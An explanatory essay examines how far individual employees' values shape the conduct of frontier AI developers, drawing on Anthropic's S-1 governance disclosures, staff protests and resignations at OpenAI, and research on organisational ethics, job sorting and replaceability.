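# How Much Individual Staff Values Shape the Conduct of AI Developers

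## What the question asks and who decides inside an AI company

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their employees have signed petitions, resigned publicly and argued with executives over what to build and whom to sell it to, and some have claimed credit when a company changed course. How much influence employees have matters to people deciding whether to work at one of these companies and to lawmakers deciding whether employees who speak out need protection. It also affects how much the public should judge the technology by the character of the people who make it.

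The question is about a company's conduct, meaning the models it releases, the contracts it signs, the money it spends on safety and the facts it discloses. The values a company professes are a separate matter and often a poor guide to its conduct.

### Who holds which decisions

The board of directors formally has the most authority. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest commitments. The chief executive sets strategy, divides the budget and usually makes the final decision on whether to release a model. Research leads choose training methods and divide computing time among experiments. Product teams decide what customers get and when, while policy teams write the rules on permitted use and draft the company's positions on legislation. Investors supply the money, and those with ordinary shares also elect the board. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group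 belong to larger corporations, so their parent companies have the final authority.

Control of Anthropic differs greatly from ordinary share ownership. The details are public because on 26 October 2026 the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure a US company makes before selling shares to the public. It has five classes of stock and is offering only one for sale. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traced parts of the design to the heads of Meta and SpaceX. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, the seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on key shareholder matters, and they decide by majority how to cast that vote. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the directors.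 Public investors therefore can't outvote the founders on those matters or choose most of the board. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of filing were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

Ordinary employees have no formal role in any of this, with one partial exception. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from a close reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, employees could decide a dispute between the founders and the trust, but only by siding with the founders.

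A company needs money no matter who controls its votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported that by 30 September 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, against third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. The commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's rate, so Anthropic has to grow. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

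Employees share in the growth because the companies pay them partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to acquire shares. Equity usually vests gradually over several years, and employees who leave early forfeit the unvested part. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that the hiring contest of 2025 drove pay packages for the most elite researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, with favourable vesting schedules. Equity ties employees' wealth to the company's valuation, so a protest that hurts the valuation might also cost them money. But employees who have vested shares and can sell them can afford to quit.

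Decisions about dangerous models also depend on a company's safety framework, its published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under a typical framework, staff test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and compare the results with a threshold the company set beforehand. If the model crosses the threshold, the framework calls for stronger protections before release, or sometimes before further training.

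Applying such rules takes judgement. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict. The people who design the tests and interpret the results therefore have some influence over a release, even if someone several levels above them makes the formal decision.

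### Voice, exit and leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* supplies the standard terms for what dissatisfied people can do about an organisation. Exit means leaving, in protest or quietly. Voice means staying and speaking up to try to change the organisation. Loyalty, in his account, discourages people from leaving and so gives voice time to work.

Hirschman had mostly customers and club members in mind, according to *Hirschman and Voice*, a chapter on how scholars of employment have borrowed his terms. Quitting a job has much larger consequences for both sides than switching brands. The employee gives up salary, unvested equity and a part in internal debates, and the company may lose someone it cannot replace for a year.

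Staff have leverage over a company to the extent that they can credibly threaten to harm it if it refuses what they ask. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) used theories of labour bargaining to assess how much leverage AI workers had. He judged their position strong because companies depended on highly skilled people who were hard to replace, the large technology firms sold to consumers and so feared bad publicity, and the workers had shown that they would act together. The lack of unions and the wide use of non-disclosure agreements weakened their position. Belfield also suggested treating staff as a "veto player" on military AI, meaning an actor whose agreement any change requires. He quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who said in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power".

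Belfield noted that this depends on conditions that could change. Workers would lose bargaining power if the supply of trained people grew faster than demand, or if the work shifted from research to routine implementation. Automating AI research would plausibly have the same effect. If Anthropic's plan for recursive self-improvement succeeds, the company may need its scarce researchers less than it does now.

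### What would the company have done anyway?

Counterfactual influence is the difference between what a company did and what it would have done without a given employee or staff action. Suppose a company had a 70% chance of dropping a contract in any case, and a staff petition raised the chance to 90%. The petition's influence was then 20 percentage points, although the signatories will probably credit it with the whole decision. Nobody can measure such chances precisely for a single decision, but the example shows why a company doing what staff asked is weak evidence that the request caused the decision. Staff may also have a smaller influence by changing the timing or terms of a decision that was coming anyway.

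So when a company does what its staff asked, four other explanations need ruling out before the staff get the credit:

- The leaders already agreed. Dated statements help here. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan to slow AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman voiced support for pacing it, as Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported. If a company slows down after that, its employees' wish for a slowdown may have added little, unless employees had persuaded the leaders earlier.
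- Outsiders forced it. Governments, courts, big customers and voters can all make refusal expensive. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives had adapted as the political backlash to AI grew, and that once they saw some regulation as inevitable they tried to shape the rules in their favour.
- It paid commercially. Anthropic lists among its core advantages a culture in which AI capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", The Straits Times reported. If that is right, it would have reason to spend on safety with no push from below. There is a complication, though. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety in order to keep top researchers. Where safety pays because staff would otherwise leave, staff values are doing the work and profit is merely the channel.
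- An incident left no choice. After a model causes serious harm, a company may halt a project whatever its employees think. The order of events is informative, and so is a comparison with rivals: if a company with quieter staff reacted the same way to a similar incident, the incident probably explains most of it.

OpenAI's political turn in 2026 shows how hard the test is to apply. Greg Brockman, the company's president, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent auditing in California. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped push the company away from resisting regulation. A spokesperson acknowledged a lot of internal debate but said that policy positions ultimately follow from what OpenAI sees in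 its own technology and how quickly its capabilities advance. Both sides have a reason to favour their own account, since employees like to think they had influence and companies don't like to appear to be steered by their staff. The cancelled donation is better evidence of staff influence than the support for the bills, because researchers had objected to that particular group. An expectation that regulation was coming would explain OpenAI's support for the two bills at least as well.

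The test can understate or overstate staff influence. It misses plans that executives never propose because they expect a revolt, since those plans leave no public trace. It can also miss influence from long ago. Anthropic's founders were employees of OpenAI until they quit in 2020, so "the leaders already agreed" is true of Anthropic partly because dissenting staff became leaders. The test can overstate influence because successful petitions are reported and remembered more than ignored ones. The four explanations are also compatible with staff influence and with one another. For example, an incident may give employees the argument they lacked, and their pressure may then determine how far the company goes in response.

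### The case for staff power

Roy Bahat, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI companies for more than a decade, made the strongest general case for staff influence in *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings essay. He argues that the people who build the models have more power in AI companies than the chief executives do.

His main reason is supply and demand. An accomplished technologist once told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Bahat grants that the number has grown, but says that very few people can improve on the best models and that their training takes years, so a company cannot quickly hire replacements. Top researchers at the time received $5 million or more a year. He thinks losing staff could be fatal to an AI developer, whereas most technology firms can survive it.

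The other half of the argument is that the people building the technology know which fixes might help and which would backfire, and can act much faster than a legislature. Even fairly new hires, he writes, can affect which features get priority and how the company tests a new model. He also expects staff to care more about risk than their bosses do, because they hear more criticism, have less pride invested in past decisions and have less reason to put the share price above everything else. He cites staff who pushed back against military contracts, asked US regulators to investigate their own employer, and threatened to leave en masse until the board reinstated a dismissed chief executive.

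Bahat concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop the release of a model. Training one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the company's leaders control those budgets. He also acknowledges that some people resigned when they found they could not change their company's direction, and that others will take their places, often with similar ideas. His remedy is for employees to organise. He imagines them having a representative on the board or a works council, the formal body through which staff in some countries advise management.

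Bahat's scarcity claim has held up fairly well. Pay has risen far above his figures, and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported that Anthropic's list of risks for investors includes a failure to retain key staff, although it counted that among the mundane risks. His claim about motives has held up less well, because an employee with a fortune in company stock has a strong reason to care about its price. As an investor in AI, Bahat may also like the idea that conscientious employees, rather than regulators, are society's "first line of defense", though he would bear part of the cost if those employees slowed their companies down. He says that people he interviewed at several AI companies confirmed the essay's general argument and that some who read drafts disagreed with parts of it.

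The opposing view is that competition and ownership determine what a developer does. A developer that holds back loses ground to its rivals, and the people who control the votes and the computing budget choose its direction. On this view, staff values matter only where the company gives up little by following them.

Both positions concern how much influence staff have over a company, but neither settles the direction of that influence. Staff influence should be assessed separately from its effect on safety, because employees may want a faster release as easily as a slower one. In 2018, Google employees opposed Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, because they objected to military work, while in 2023, OpenAI staff signed a letter demanding the return of their chief executive.

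Staff also disagree among themselves. In November 2026 the news site Axios, drawing on more than two dozen sources, described growing alarm inside OpenAI and Anthropic over their unreleased models. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* presented this as part of a wider tension between worried workers and a management intent on keeping up with competitors. But according to Daily Sabah's summary of the same reporting, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders believed the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

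## Personal character and workplace conditions as causes of conduct

People who discuss a corporate scandal often ask whether to blame a few "bad apples" or a "bad barrel", meaning a workplace that encouraged the wrongdoing. In the similar debate over staff power in AI companies, one side points to the people who build the models and the other to ownership and competition. Researchers have measured both kinds of cause for decades, in ordinary workplaces and in laboratories.

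### What predicts an unethical choice

The broadest measurement comes from *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010), a meta-analysis drawing on more than 30 years of research into unethical decisions at work. It combined the results from 136 samples of employees and university students, 43,914 people in all, and sorted the possible causes into traits of the person, features of the moral issue and features of the workplace.

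The table gives the main correlations between these causes and unethical choice, following *Rotten Apples, Bad Barrels and Sticky Situations* (Barends, Capezio and colleagues, 2019), an evidence review for the CIPD, the British professional body for human resources staff. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship. The last column gives the square of each correlation, which is the share of the variation in unethical choice associated with that cause.

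| Factor | Kind | Unethical choice is | Size of correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (a cynical, manipulative personality) | Person | More likely | 0.27 | 7% |
| More advanced moral reasoning | Person | Less likely | 0.16 | 3% |
| Tendency to blame outside forces | Person | More likely | 0.13 | 2% |
| Peers agree that the act is wrong | Issue | Less likely | 0.34 | 12% |
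| Ethical climate, three types | Workplace | Depends on the type | 0.14 to 0.31 | 2% to 10% |
| A code of conduct exists | Workplace | Barely affected | Under 0.1 | Under 1% |
| The organisation enforces its code | Workplace | Less likely | Over 0.4 | Over 16% |

Differences in Machiavellianism account statistically for about 7% of the differences between people in unethical choice. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59% of people above the median for Machiavellianism will also be above the median for unethical choice, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. An employer who screened applicants for the trait would therefore misjudge many of them.

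The climates in the table differ in what colleagues treat as normal. Unethical choices were more common where everyone looked out for themselves and less common where people cared about others or took rules seriously. Age and gender made little difference after the researchers accounted for other factors.

Enforcement has the strongest link in the table, but this doesn't prove that workplaces matter more than people. An employee who bends the rules may also say that nobody enforces them, which inflates the correlation when the same person describes the workplace and reports their own conduct. Barends and colleagues point out that the 2010 team did not assess the quality of the studies it pooled, and that some of the correlations came from small samples. The percentages can't be added together either, because the causes overlap.

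Some traits have stronger links than those in the table. Barends and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis of 245 samples in which narcissism correlated at 0.43 with counterproductive work behaviour, meaning acts that harm the employer or its members. That is about as strong as the link for enforcement, although the outcome is different and the reviewers gave the analysis a low grade for method. According to *Bad Apples or Bad Barrels* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and O'Boyle, 2011), studies of counterproductive behaviour had concentrated largely on individuals' traits and perceptions, so less was known about the effects of groups and organisations.

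### Conditions that experimenters can change

In experiments, the researcher sets the conditions, so the results don't rely on people describing their own workplaces. The most useful experimental evidence in the CIPD review is a 2017 meta-analysis by Belle and Cantarelli of 137 experiments on unethical behaviour. Monitoring reduced unethical behaviour by 0.84 standard deviations, so the average monitored participant behaved better than about 80% of the unmonitored ones. On the scale used in the table, that is a correlation of roughly 0.39. Social influences, such as seeing other people misbehave, raised unethical behaviour by 0.48 standard deviations, and moral reminders lowered it by 0.43. Most of these experiments took place in laboratories, and most used students.

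Barends and colleagues list greed and egocentrism among the individual causes, writing that greedy and egocentric people are more likely to act unethically. But many of the experiments they rely on did not measure anyone's character. To study greed, experimenters prompted people to think about money, offered them cash incentives or left them worse off than their peers. To study egocentrism, they introduced competition or a conflict of interest. An employer can create all of these conditions, so the review's evidence supports workplace conditions as a cause more than its headings suggest. Employees with a large equity stake face such a conflict of interest whenever safety threatens the share price, however decent they were when they joined.

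The review probably overstates how strong the causes are in general, because it selected studies with a medium or large effect. That doesn't undermine its main conclusion that no single factor explains most unethical behaviour and that employers have no "silver bullets" for preventing it.

A leader's character can also become a workplace condition for everyone who works under them. *The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees' Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour* (Harun and Taib, 2026) reviews research on wrongdoing that employees commit to help their employer, such as hiding information from customers. It includes 12 of the 129 studies identified, covering 6,892 people in China, Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, Iran and the United States. Employees whose leaders were abusive, authoritarian or themselves willing to break rules for the organisation were moderately more likely to do wrong on its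 behalf.

This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments because it came from surveys, which can't establish that the leaders caused the behaviour, and because results varied a lot between studies. One statistical test suggested that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished, though a second found too little sign of missing studies to justify changing the estimate. Harun and Taib also describe earlier work in which employees who identified strongly with their organisation's mission justified unethical acts as necessary for its success. If that holds generally, sincere belief in a company's mission, which is why many people join AI developers, isn't a reliable safeguard.

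### How much one executive changes

Some employees have more influence than others, and averages across thousands of them don't show this. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) tried to measure how much individual top managers change what a company does. They followed executives who moved from one firm to another, which let them separate the manager's effect from the company's.

Suppose a finance chief works at one company and then at another. If each company borrows more than usual while she is there, and more than general conditions in those years would explain, economists attribute the extra borrowing to her and call it a manager fixed effect. Bertrand and Schoar found such effects across a wide range of decisions, and the effects explained a significant part of the differences between firms in investment, finance and organisation.

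If that is right, replacing a chief executive can change company policy even when the owners, the market and most of the staff stay the same. But a board that has already decided to expand will look for an executive known for expanding, and researchers using the method would then credit the executive with a change that the board wanted anyway. Whether fixed effects capture a manager's style is also in dispute, and *Revisiting Managerial "Style"* (Jarosiewicz and Ross, 2023) examines the replicability and falsifiability of the 2003 results. The method also requires executives who have worked at more than one firm in the data, so it can't be used to assess an AI company founder who has only ever run one company.

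A model by Dessein and Santos, in *Managerial Style and Attention*, gives a reason to expect executives to matter more in AI than in most industries. In the model, managers have limited attention. When a business is complex, they divide it in ways that magnify small initial differences in expertise, so similar firms can end up behaving very differently. When a business is simpler, they divide it in ways that reduce those differences. Frontier AI development is surely complex in this sense, so the model predicts that a chief executive who came from safety research would run a company quite differently from one who came from product sales. However, the model is about what managers know, and two executives with the same training may still have different values.

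### How one person damages a team

Even an employee who is not an executive can do a lot of harm to a small group. Felps, Mitchell and Byington (2006) reviewed the evidence in *How, When, and Why Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* and proposed an explanation. They define a bad apple as someone who persistently withholds effort, spreads a negative mood, or violates norms of respect, for example by humiliating colleagues. They exclude theft, cheating and sabotage, as well as disagreement about how to reach the group's goals, since dissent may improve a group's work. An engineer who keeps objecting to a release is therefore not a bad apple in their sense.

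In their account, teammates first try to change the person's behaviour by criticising them or withholding praise. If that fails, they try to remove the person or work around them. Both responses require some power, so teammates can do neither when the person has seniority, connections or unique knowledge. They then protect themselves by withdrawing, lashing out or doing less work. If one member shirks, for instance, the others feel exploited and reduce their own effort, so the team loses far more than one person's contribution.

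The best evidence they cite is a 1998 study by Barrick and colleagues of 51 manufacturing teams. The score of a team's least agreeable member correlated 0.50 with how well the team communicated and 0.32 with its performance. The lowest score on a team predicted how members got along and shared the work substantially better than the team's average or highest score did. In a laboratory study of creativity, groups of socially calm people produced an average of 85.5 ideas, and groups of anxious people produced 45.8. Groups with two of each produced 53.2, which is closer to the anxious groups' average than to the halfway point.

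The evidence has gaps, some of which Felps and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the studies measured personality rather than destructive behaviour, and they found the worst-member effect while looking for something else. With only 51 teams, a correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.55. In one experiment, bad moods did not spread through a group more completely than good ones.

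Still, the explanation given for the asymmetry is plausible. When each person's work depends on everyone else's, one member's failure can stop the team's work, but no member can make it succeed alone. That suggests one employee of an AI company can more easily damage a team than improve it.

AI companies may find such people unusually hard to remove, because a researcher the company can't replace has the kind of power Felps and colleagues describe. Barends and colleagues cite a randomised study in which people treated top performers more leniently than low performers for the same unethical conduct. The effect on safety is less clear. Dysfunction might cause a team testing a model for dangerous abilities to miss one, but it might only delay a team building the model.

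### Applying the results to frontier AI developers

None of these studies sampled a frontier AI developer, and many asked people what they would do in an imagined situation. The use of imagined situations may be less of a problem than it seems, because Kish-Gephart and colleagues unexpectedly found that several factors predicted actual behaviour better than they predicted intentions. They suggested that some unethical acts come more from impulse than from calculation, in which case surveys of intentions would understate the effect of those factors. But a company usually decides whether to release a model after weeks of tests and meetings, so findings about impulsive acts may apply better to an engineer tempted to falsify a test than to the executives who read the results.

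A bigger difficulty is that the studies mostly explain choices by individuals, while a release or a military contract involves many people. For individual conduct, small correlations can matter across a large workforce. Suppose Machiavellianism's correlation of 0.27 with unethical choice is causal, and one company's staff score on average one standard deviation lower on the trait than a rival's. Their average for unethical choice would be only 0.27 standard deviations lower. But if 2.3% of the rival's employees were extreme enough to commit some serious breach, only about 1.2% of the first company's would be. Careful recruitment could therefore prevent a good number of individual breaches, such as faked results or stolen data. It would do much less about a decision that three executives make in a meeting, because the other employees have no say in it.

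Another difference is that most of this research concerns acts that nearly everyone condemns, like lying or fraud. People are less likely to do something when their peers agree that it is wrong, but people inside AI companies often disagree about what is wrong, as the split among insiders over the unreleased models showed. An executive who proceeds despite such a split doesn't face the united disapproval that restrains an embezzler. The studies also can't establish which side is right, so they can't show that more scrupulous employees would make a company safer.

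Workplace conditions predict what sort of misconduct to expect. Barends and colleagues cite experiments in which competition between organisations made people more willing to do wrong for their employer's benefit, and others in which very hard goals combined with financial rewards led to more unethical behaviour. Frontier developers have intense competition, ambitious targets and employees with equity. Misconduct there is therefore more likely to come from a conscientious employee who plays down a worrying test result to protect the company than from someone who wants to cause harm. Better hiring alone wouldn't stop conscientious employees from doing this.

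The finding about codes of conduct applies most directly, because a safety framework resembles a code in being a set of rules that a company writes and applies to itself. If frameworks work as codes do, a framework changes conduct a good deal when the company enforces it, but very little when the company only publishes it. The CIPD advises employers to enforce codes consistently for all employees, since high performers are less likely to be reprimanded. For an AI developer, that means applying the framework to its most valuable model and its most valuable researcher as strictly as to any other. An outsider judging a framework should look for occasions when the company delayed a profitable release, or disciplined someone it could not easily replace, because the rules required it.

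## Joining, staying and resigning

Sorting, the process by which people with certain values end up in certain jobs, starts before anyone applies. Some people rule out working for an AI developer before a recruiter can screen them for character, while others have wanted to work there for years. Sorting affects how many employees worry about what their company is doing, and who would replace them if they left.

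### Attraction to a mission

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models organisations such as public bureaucracies and private nonprofits, whose staff often believe in the organisation's purpose. It concludes that an organisation works more efficiently and has less need for strong financial incentives when its staff share its mission.

A simple version of the idea shows why. A worker chooses how much effort, e, to put into a project, where e is also the probability that the project succeeds. Her effort has a disutility of e²/2. If the project succeeds, the employer gains π and pays her a bonus of b, and she gets satisfaction worth m from advancing a mission she cares about. Her best choice is e = b + m, because any further effort would add more disutility than expected benefit. An employer who knows this does best by offering b = (π − m)/2, provided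 the worker has no better offer elsewhere.

If success is worth 0.8 to the employer and the worker is indifferent to the mission, the best bonus is 0.4 and the project succeeds 40% of the time. If she values the mission at 0.4, the best bonus falls to 0.2 and the success rate rises to 60%. The employer's expected gain after paying the bonus more than doubles, from 0.16 to 0.36.

If the employer abandons the mission but keeps the bonus at 0.2, her effort falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and doubling the bonus would only bring it back to 0.4. So a company that recruits believers saves money while it keeps to the mission and loses money when it abandons the mission. Besley and Ghatak warn that matching staff to a mission can entrench conservatism. In an AI company, that conservatism gives staff some leverage even if nobody resigns. But it protects whatever mission people joined for, so an employee who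 joined to build powerful AI quickly would resist a slowdown.

### Aversion to immoral work

Other workers avoid jobs they think are wrong. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, studied jobs in industries that people generally consider immoral, such as tobacco and weapons. In their model, a worker subtracts the cost of effort from the wage, then subtracts her aversion to immoral work multiplied by how immoral the job seems. She accepts the job if what remains is at least as good as her best alternative. The model predicts that employers must pay more for work that seems immoral, because many people refuse it, and that the people who take it are those who mind least.

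To test the first prediction, the researchers asked students and a broadly representative sample of Swiss residents to rate how immoral they found different industries, then compared the ratings with wages from the Swiss labour force survey. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid between 7.4% and 14.8% more, depending on which industries were included and who rated them. These figures account for age, experience, managerial duties, industry size and several other differences. But the industries seen as immoral may also be unpleasant or risky in ways the data don't record, so the researchers also ran two laboratory experiments.

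In the first, 240 participants began with a dice game in which they could lie for money at the expense of a partner and a children's charity. The researchers classed 27.5% of them as having low moral concern, because they lied for gain at least once and never told a lie that lost them money. Participants then competed for jobs in groups of six over 15 rounds. In the immoral job, workers had to recommend the one option out of ten that would lose money for a client and for malaria treatment, and state in writing that it was the best. In the neutral version, workers recommended a good option.

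The second experiment, with 354 participants, bears more directly on AI companies. Workers in the immoral job chose a false statement about gun deaths to show to Americans, and moved donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which most participants disliked. Refusing the job did not reduce the harm, because the researchers fixed the number of jobs at four and had a computer do any that people refused. But a worker who took the job could reduce the harm by giving up 0.20 Swiss francs (about 20 US cents) to move a smaller donation.

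| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Could refusing the job reduce the harm? | Yes | No |
| Could a hired worker reduce the harm? | No | Yes, at a small cost |
| Scrupulous participants sought the immoral job | 61.6% of the time | 79.4% of the time |
| Less scrupulous participants sought it | 90.6% | 96.8% |
| Scrupulous participants had the job | 50% | 44% |
| Less scrupulous participants had it | 76% | 65% |
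| Extra pay compared with neutral work | 2.58 francs | 0.53 francs |

The two groups behaved much alike in neutral work, so the gaps in the table come from the immorality of the job. The second experiment also shows that scrupulous participants cared about more than results. They avoided the immoral job even though it offered the same chance to do good as a matching moral job that moved money the other way. One of them asked to leave the experiment and gave up substantial earnings, knowing that this would not change the donations.

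Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people in the immoral job paid to reduce the harm about 34% of the time, while people in the moral job paid to increase the benefit 17% of the time. Higher wages may explain part of the gap, which shrank to about 10 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for pay. The researchers also suggest that some workers were making up for having taken the immoral job. Even if a job attracts less scrupulous people, they won't necessarily behave as badly as it allows.

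### Who ends up at an AI company

Worry about frontier AI probably leads some people to join a developer because they see it as the best way to make the technology safer, and leads others to stay away because they think working there would contribute to the danger. The worried people who join are therefore mostly those who already believe in working from the inside, so their presence is weak evidence that this belief is correct.

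Safety-minded staff also move between companies. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team until he quit in protest in 2024, became co-lead of a similar team at Anthropic, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. Fortune (2024) named eight more OpenAI researchers who left that year, and reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also quit, believed resignations had decimated the company's researchers working on the dangers of future AI. These cases are consistent with staff sorting themselves between companies by their values. Measuring that sorting would require departure rates for safety researchers and comparable engineers at each company, with some record of why people left and where they went.

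Elite researchers are scarce, which would raise their pay even at a company everyone admired. High pay at AI companies therefore doesn't show that their employees want compensation for doing something wrong. A fairer test would compare offers to the same researcher from developers with different reputations.

The experiments suggest that a bad reputation may affect recruitment more than a good one. Scrupulous participants were no more drawn to the moral job than the others were, and its wages were no lower than those for neutral work. If AI recruitment follows the same pattern, a reputation for recklessness will repel conscientious candidates more reliably than a reputation for safety attracts them. Other evidence points the other way. In one field experiment cited by Schneider and colleagues, a firm that advertised its work as socially oriented got substantially more applicants. The participants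 in the moral-job experiments were also mostly Swiss students playing for small sums, and they largely agreed about which charity was the bad one, whereas people considering a job at an AI developer have no such agreement.

### What would a replacement do?

Taking a job changes a company's conduct only if the person does something that the next candidate would not have done. This is the replaceability argument, and a simple formula expresses it:

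influence = discretion × (the employee's choices − the replacement's choices)

Discretion is how much of the outcome the jobholder gets to decide. A tester might see 20 borderline safety results a year and decide by herself, for each of 10 of them, whether to report it to management. If she would report 80% of those 10 and her replacement would report 50%, her influence is 10 × (0.8 − 0.5), or three extra reports a year. Her influence is zero if the replacement is equally cautious or a manager makes all the decisions, and negative if the replacement is more cautious.

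In the second Swiss experiment, scrupulous workers chose the costly good deed 40% of the time and the others 16%, across the moral and immoral jobs combined. In the immoral job, that choice reduced the harm, measured as the change in the gap between the two charities' donations, from 1.20 francs to 0.80. Replacing a less scrupulous worker with a scrupulous one would therefore prevent about 0.40 × (0.40 − 0.16) = 0.10 francs of harm per job, or 8%. Even replacing someone who never chose the good deed with someone who always did would prevent only a third of the harm, since the job itself determined the rest.

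Sorting affects who would replace an employee, and therefore how much difference that employee makes. If most conscientious people avoid a company, the next candidate is likely to be less conscientious, so a conscientious person who joins anyway can make a larger difference. That difference is smaller at a company with many safety-minded applicants. A researcher worried about safety might therefore have more influence at a developer that people like her avoid, provided its managers allow her some discretion.

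The formula leaves out the possibility that nobody else suitable would take the job. In that case, joining gives the company a worker it would otherwise lack, and the company gets more done. The formula also treats the employee and her replacement as equally skilled. If she is much better at the work, her contribution to the company's progress may outweigh the effect of her caution.

### The case for joining a company one distrusts

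The argument for joining depends most on how much discretion employees have. Many decisions about testing and disclosure never reach the chief executive, and an employee, unlike an outside critic, is present when they come up. She also learns which dangers are real and which safeguards work. If an accident makes the company willing to change, someone inside may have a plan ready. Her discretion grows if she rises to a senior post, so she may have more influence in her fifth year than a low estimate for her first would suggest.

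Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues more broadly that regulation alone will not prevent the harms, because states often have reasons to rely on powerful companies instead of restraining them. Like Belfield and Bahat, she thinks AI researchers and engineers can shape which systems get built because their skills are scarce. She proposes working with them to develop tools and practices for reflecting on the political effects of their work. Her position paper presents no new data, and she acknowledges some evidence that resistance to military work has weakened in recent years.

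The best argument against joining is that the researchers who are hardest to replace, and so have the most power to object, also speed up the company most. If a researcher thinks the company is going too fast, her objections have to slow it by more than her research accelerates it. This is plausible for someone who runs safety tests and can hold up a release, but much less plausible for someone who improves the training of new models and hopes to persuade colleagues informally.

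Employment may also change the employee. She acquires equity, friends on the team and an identity tied to the mission, so before joining she can predict how she will act on her first day better than how she will act in her fourth year. Her presence may also help the company recruit other people who share her doubts.

Management can also take the discretion away. Tech Brew (2026), citing the newsletter Platformer, reported in February that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team. The company had created the team in 2024 to keep the development of AI that surpasses human ability consistent with its founding mission of benefiting humanity. The team's leader said the research was wrapping up and became "chief futurist". Someone who had joined OpenAI to work on that team would have had to start again elsewhere in the company.

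Some people would refuse the job even if all these calculations favoured taking it, as the scrupulous participants in Zurich did. They object to doing the work themselves, whoever else would do it. A replaceability calculation counts only consequences, so it can show that refusing may have no effect on the company, but not that the objection is mistaken.

A candidate who cares mainly about consequences has a good case for joining when the post carries real authority over safety and the person who would probably fill it otherwise is careless. The case is weak when the post mainly advances AI capabilities, as most technical posts at a developer probably do.

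### What a protest resignation does

Resigning in protest is more convincing than only voicing alarm, because a person who gives up a salary and unvested equity probably means it. Outsiders, who can't inspect the company's unreleased models, learn from her resignation that someone with inside knowledge found the situation bad enough to leave. The resignation is weaker evidence if she had already sold her shares or had a better offer from a rival, because she then gave up little by leaving. Even if she is sincere, she may be wrong about the risk.

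An employee who resigns makes an immediate sacrifice, while any benefit is uncertain and goes mostly to other people. She also loses access to internal information, so her criticism may soon be out of date in a field that changes monthly. She has the most leverage before she leaves, while the company can still act to keep her.

Resigning also removes a critic from the company. Suppose a developer has 100 employees, 20 of whom are worried about safety. Ten of the worried employees resign in protest, and the company replaces them from a pool in which one person in ten is worried. One of the ten replacements is therefore worried, so the worried share of staff falls from 20% to 11%.

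For the worried group to stay as large as it was, nine of the remaining employees would have to change their minds. This could happen, because people take notice when ten colleagues resign. The publicity could also restore the group by attracting more worried applicants, but people who share the leavers' concerns are the most likely to be put off applying. Otherwise, the resignations have to achieve enough outside the company, through public opinion or legislation, to make up for having nine fewer sceptics in every later debate about a release.

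A developer can lose more than the person who resigns. Miles Brundage headed a group at OpenAI that studied readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. When he resigned in 2024, he announced that the company was disbanding the group and moving its members to other teams, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He planned to speak independently on AI policy. His exit may have improved the public debate, but OpenAI lost the team that studied whether it was ready.

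### Leaving to found a rival

According to *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר*, a report from the Israeli news site ynet, the OpenAI employees who quit in 2020 and went on to found Anthropic wanted to take a stricter ethical line, partly through "constitutional" AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles. Founding a company greatly increased their discretion, as the formula uses the term, because it gave them control over budgets and releases that they would not have had as employees.

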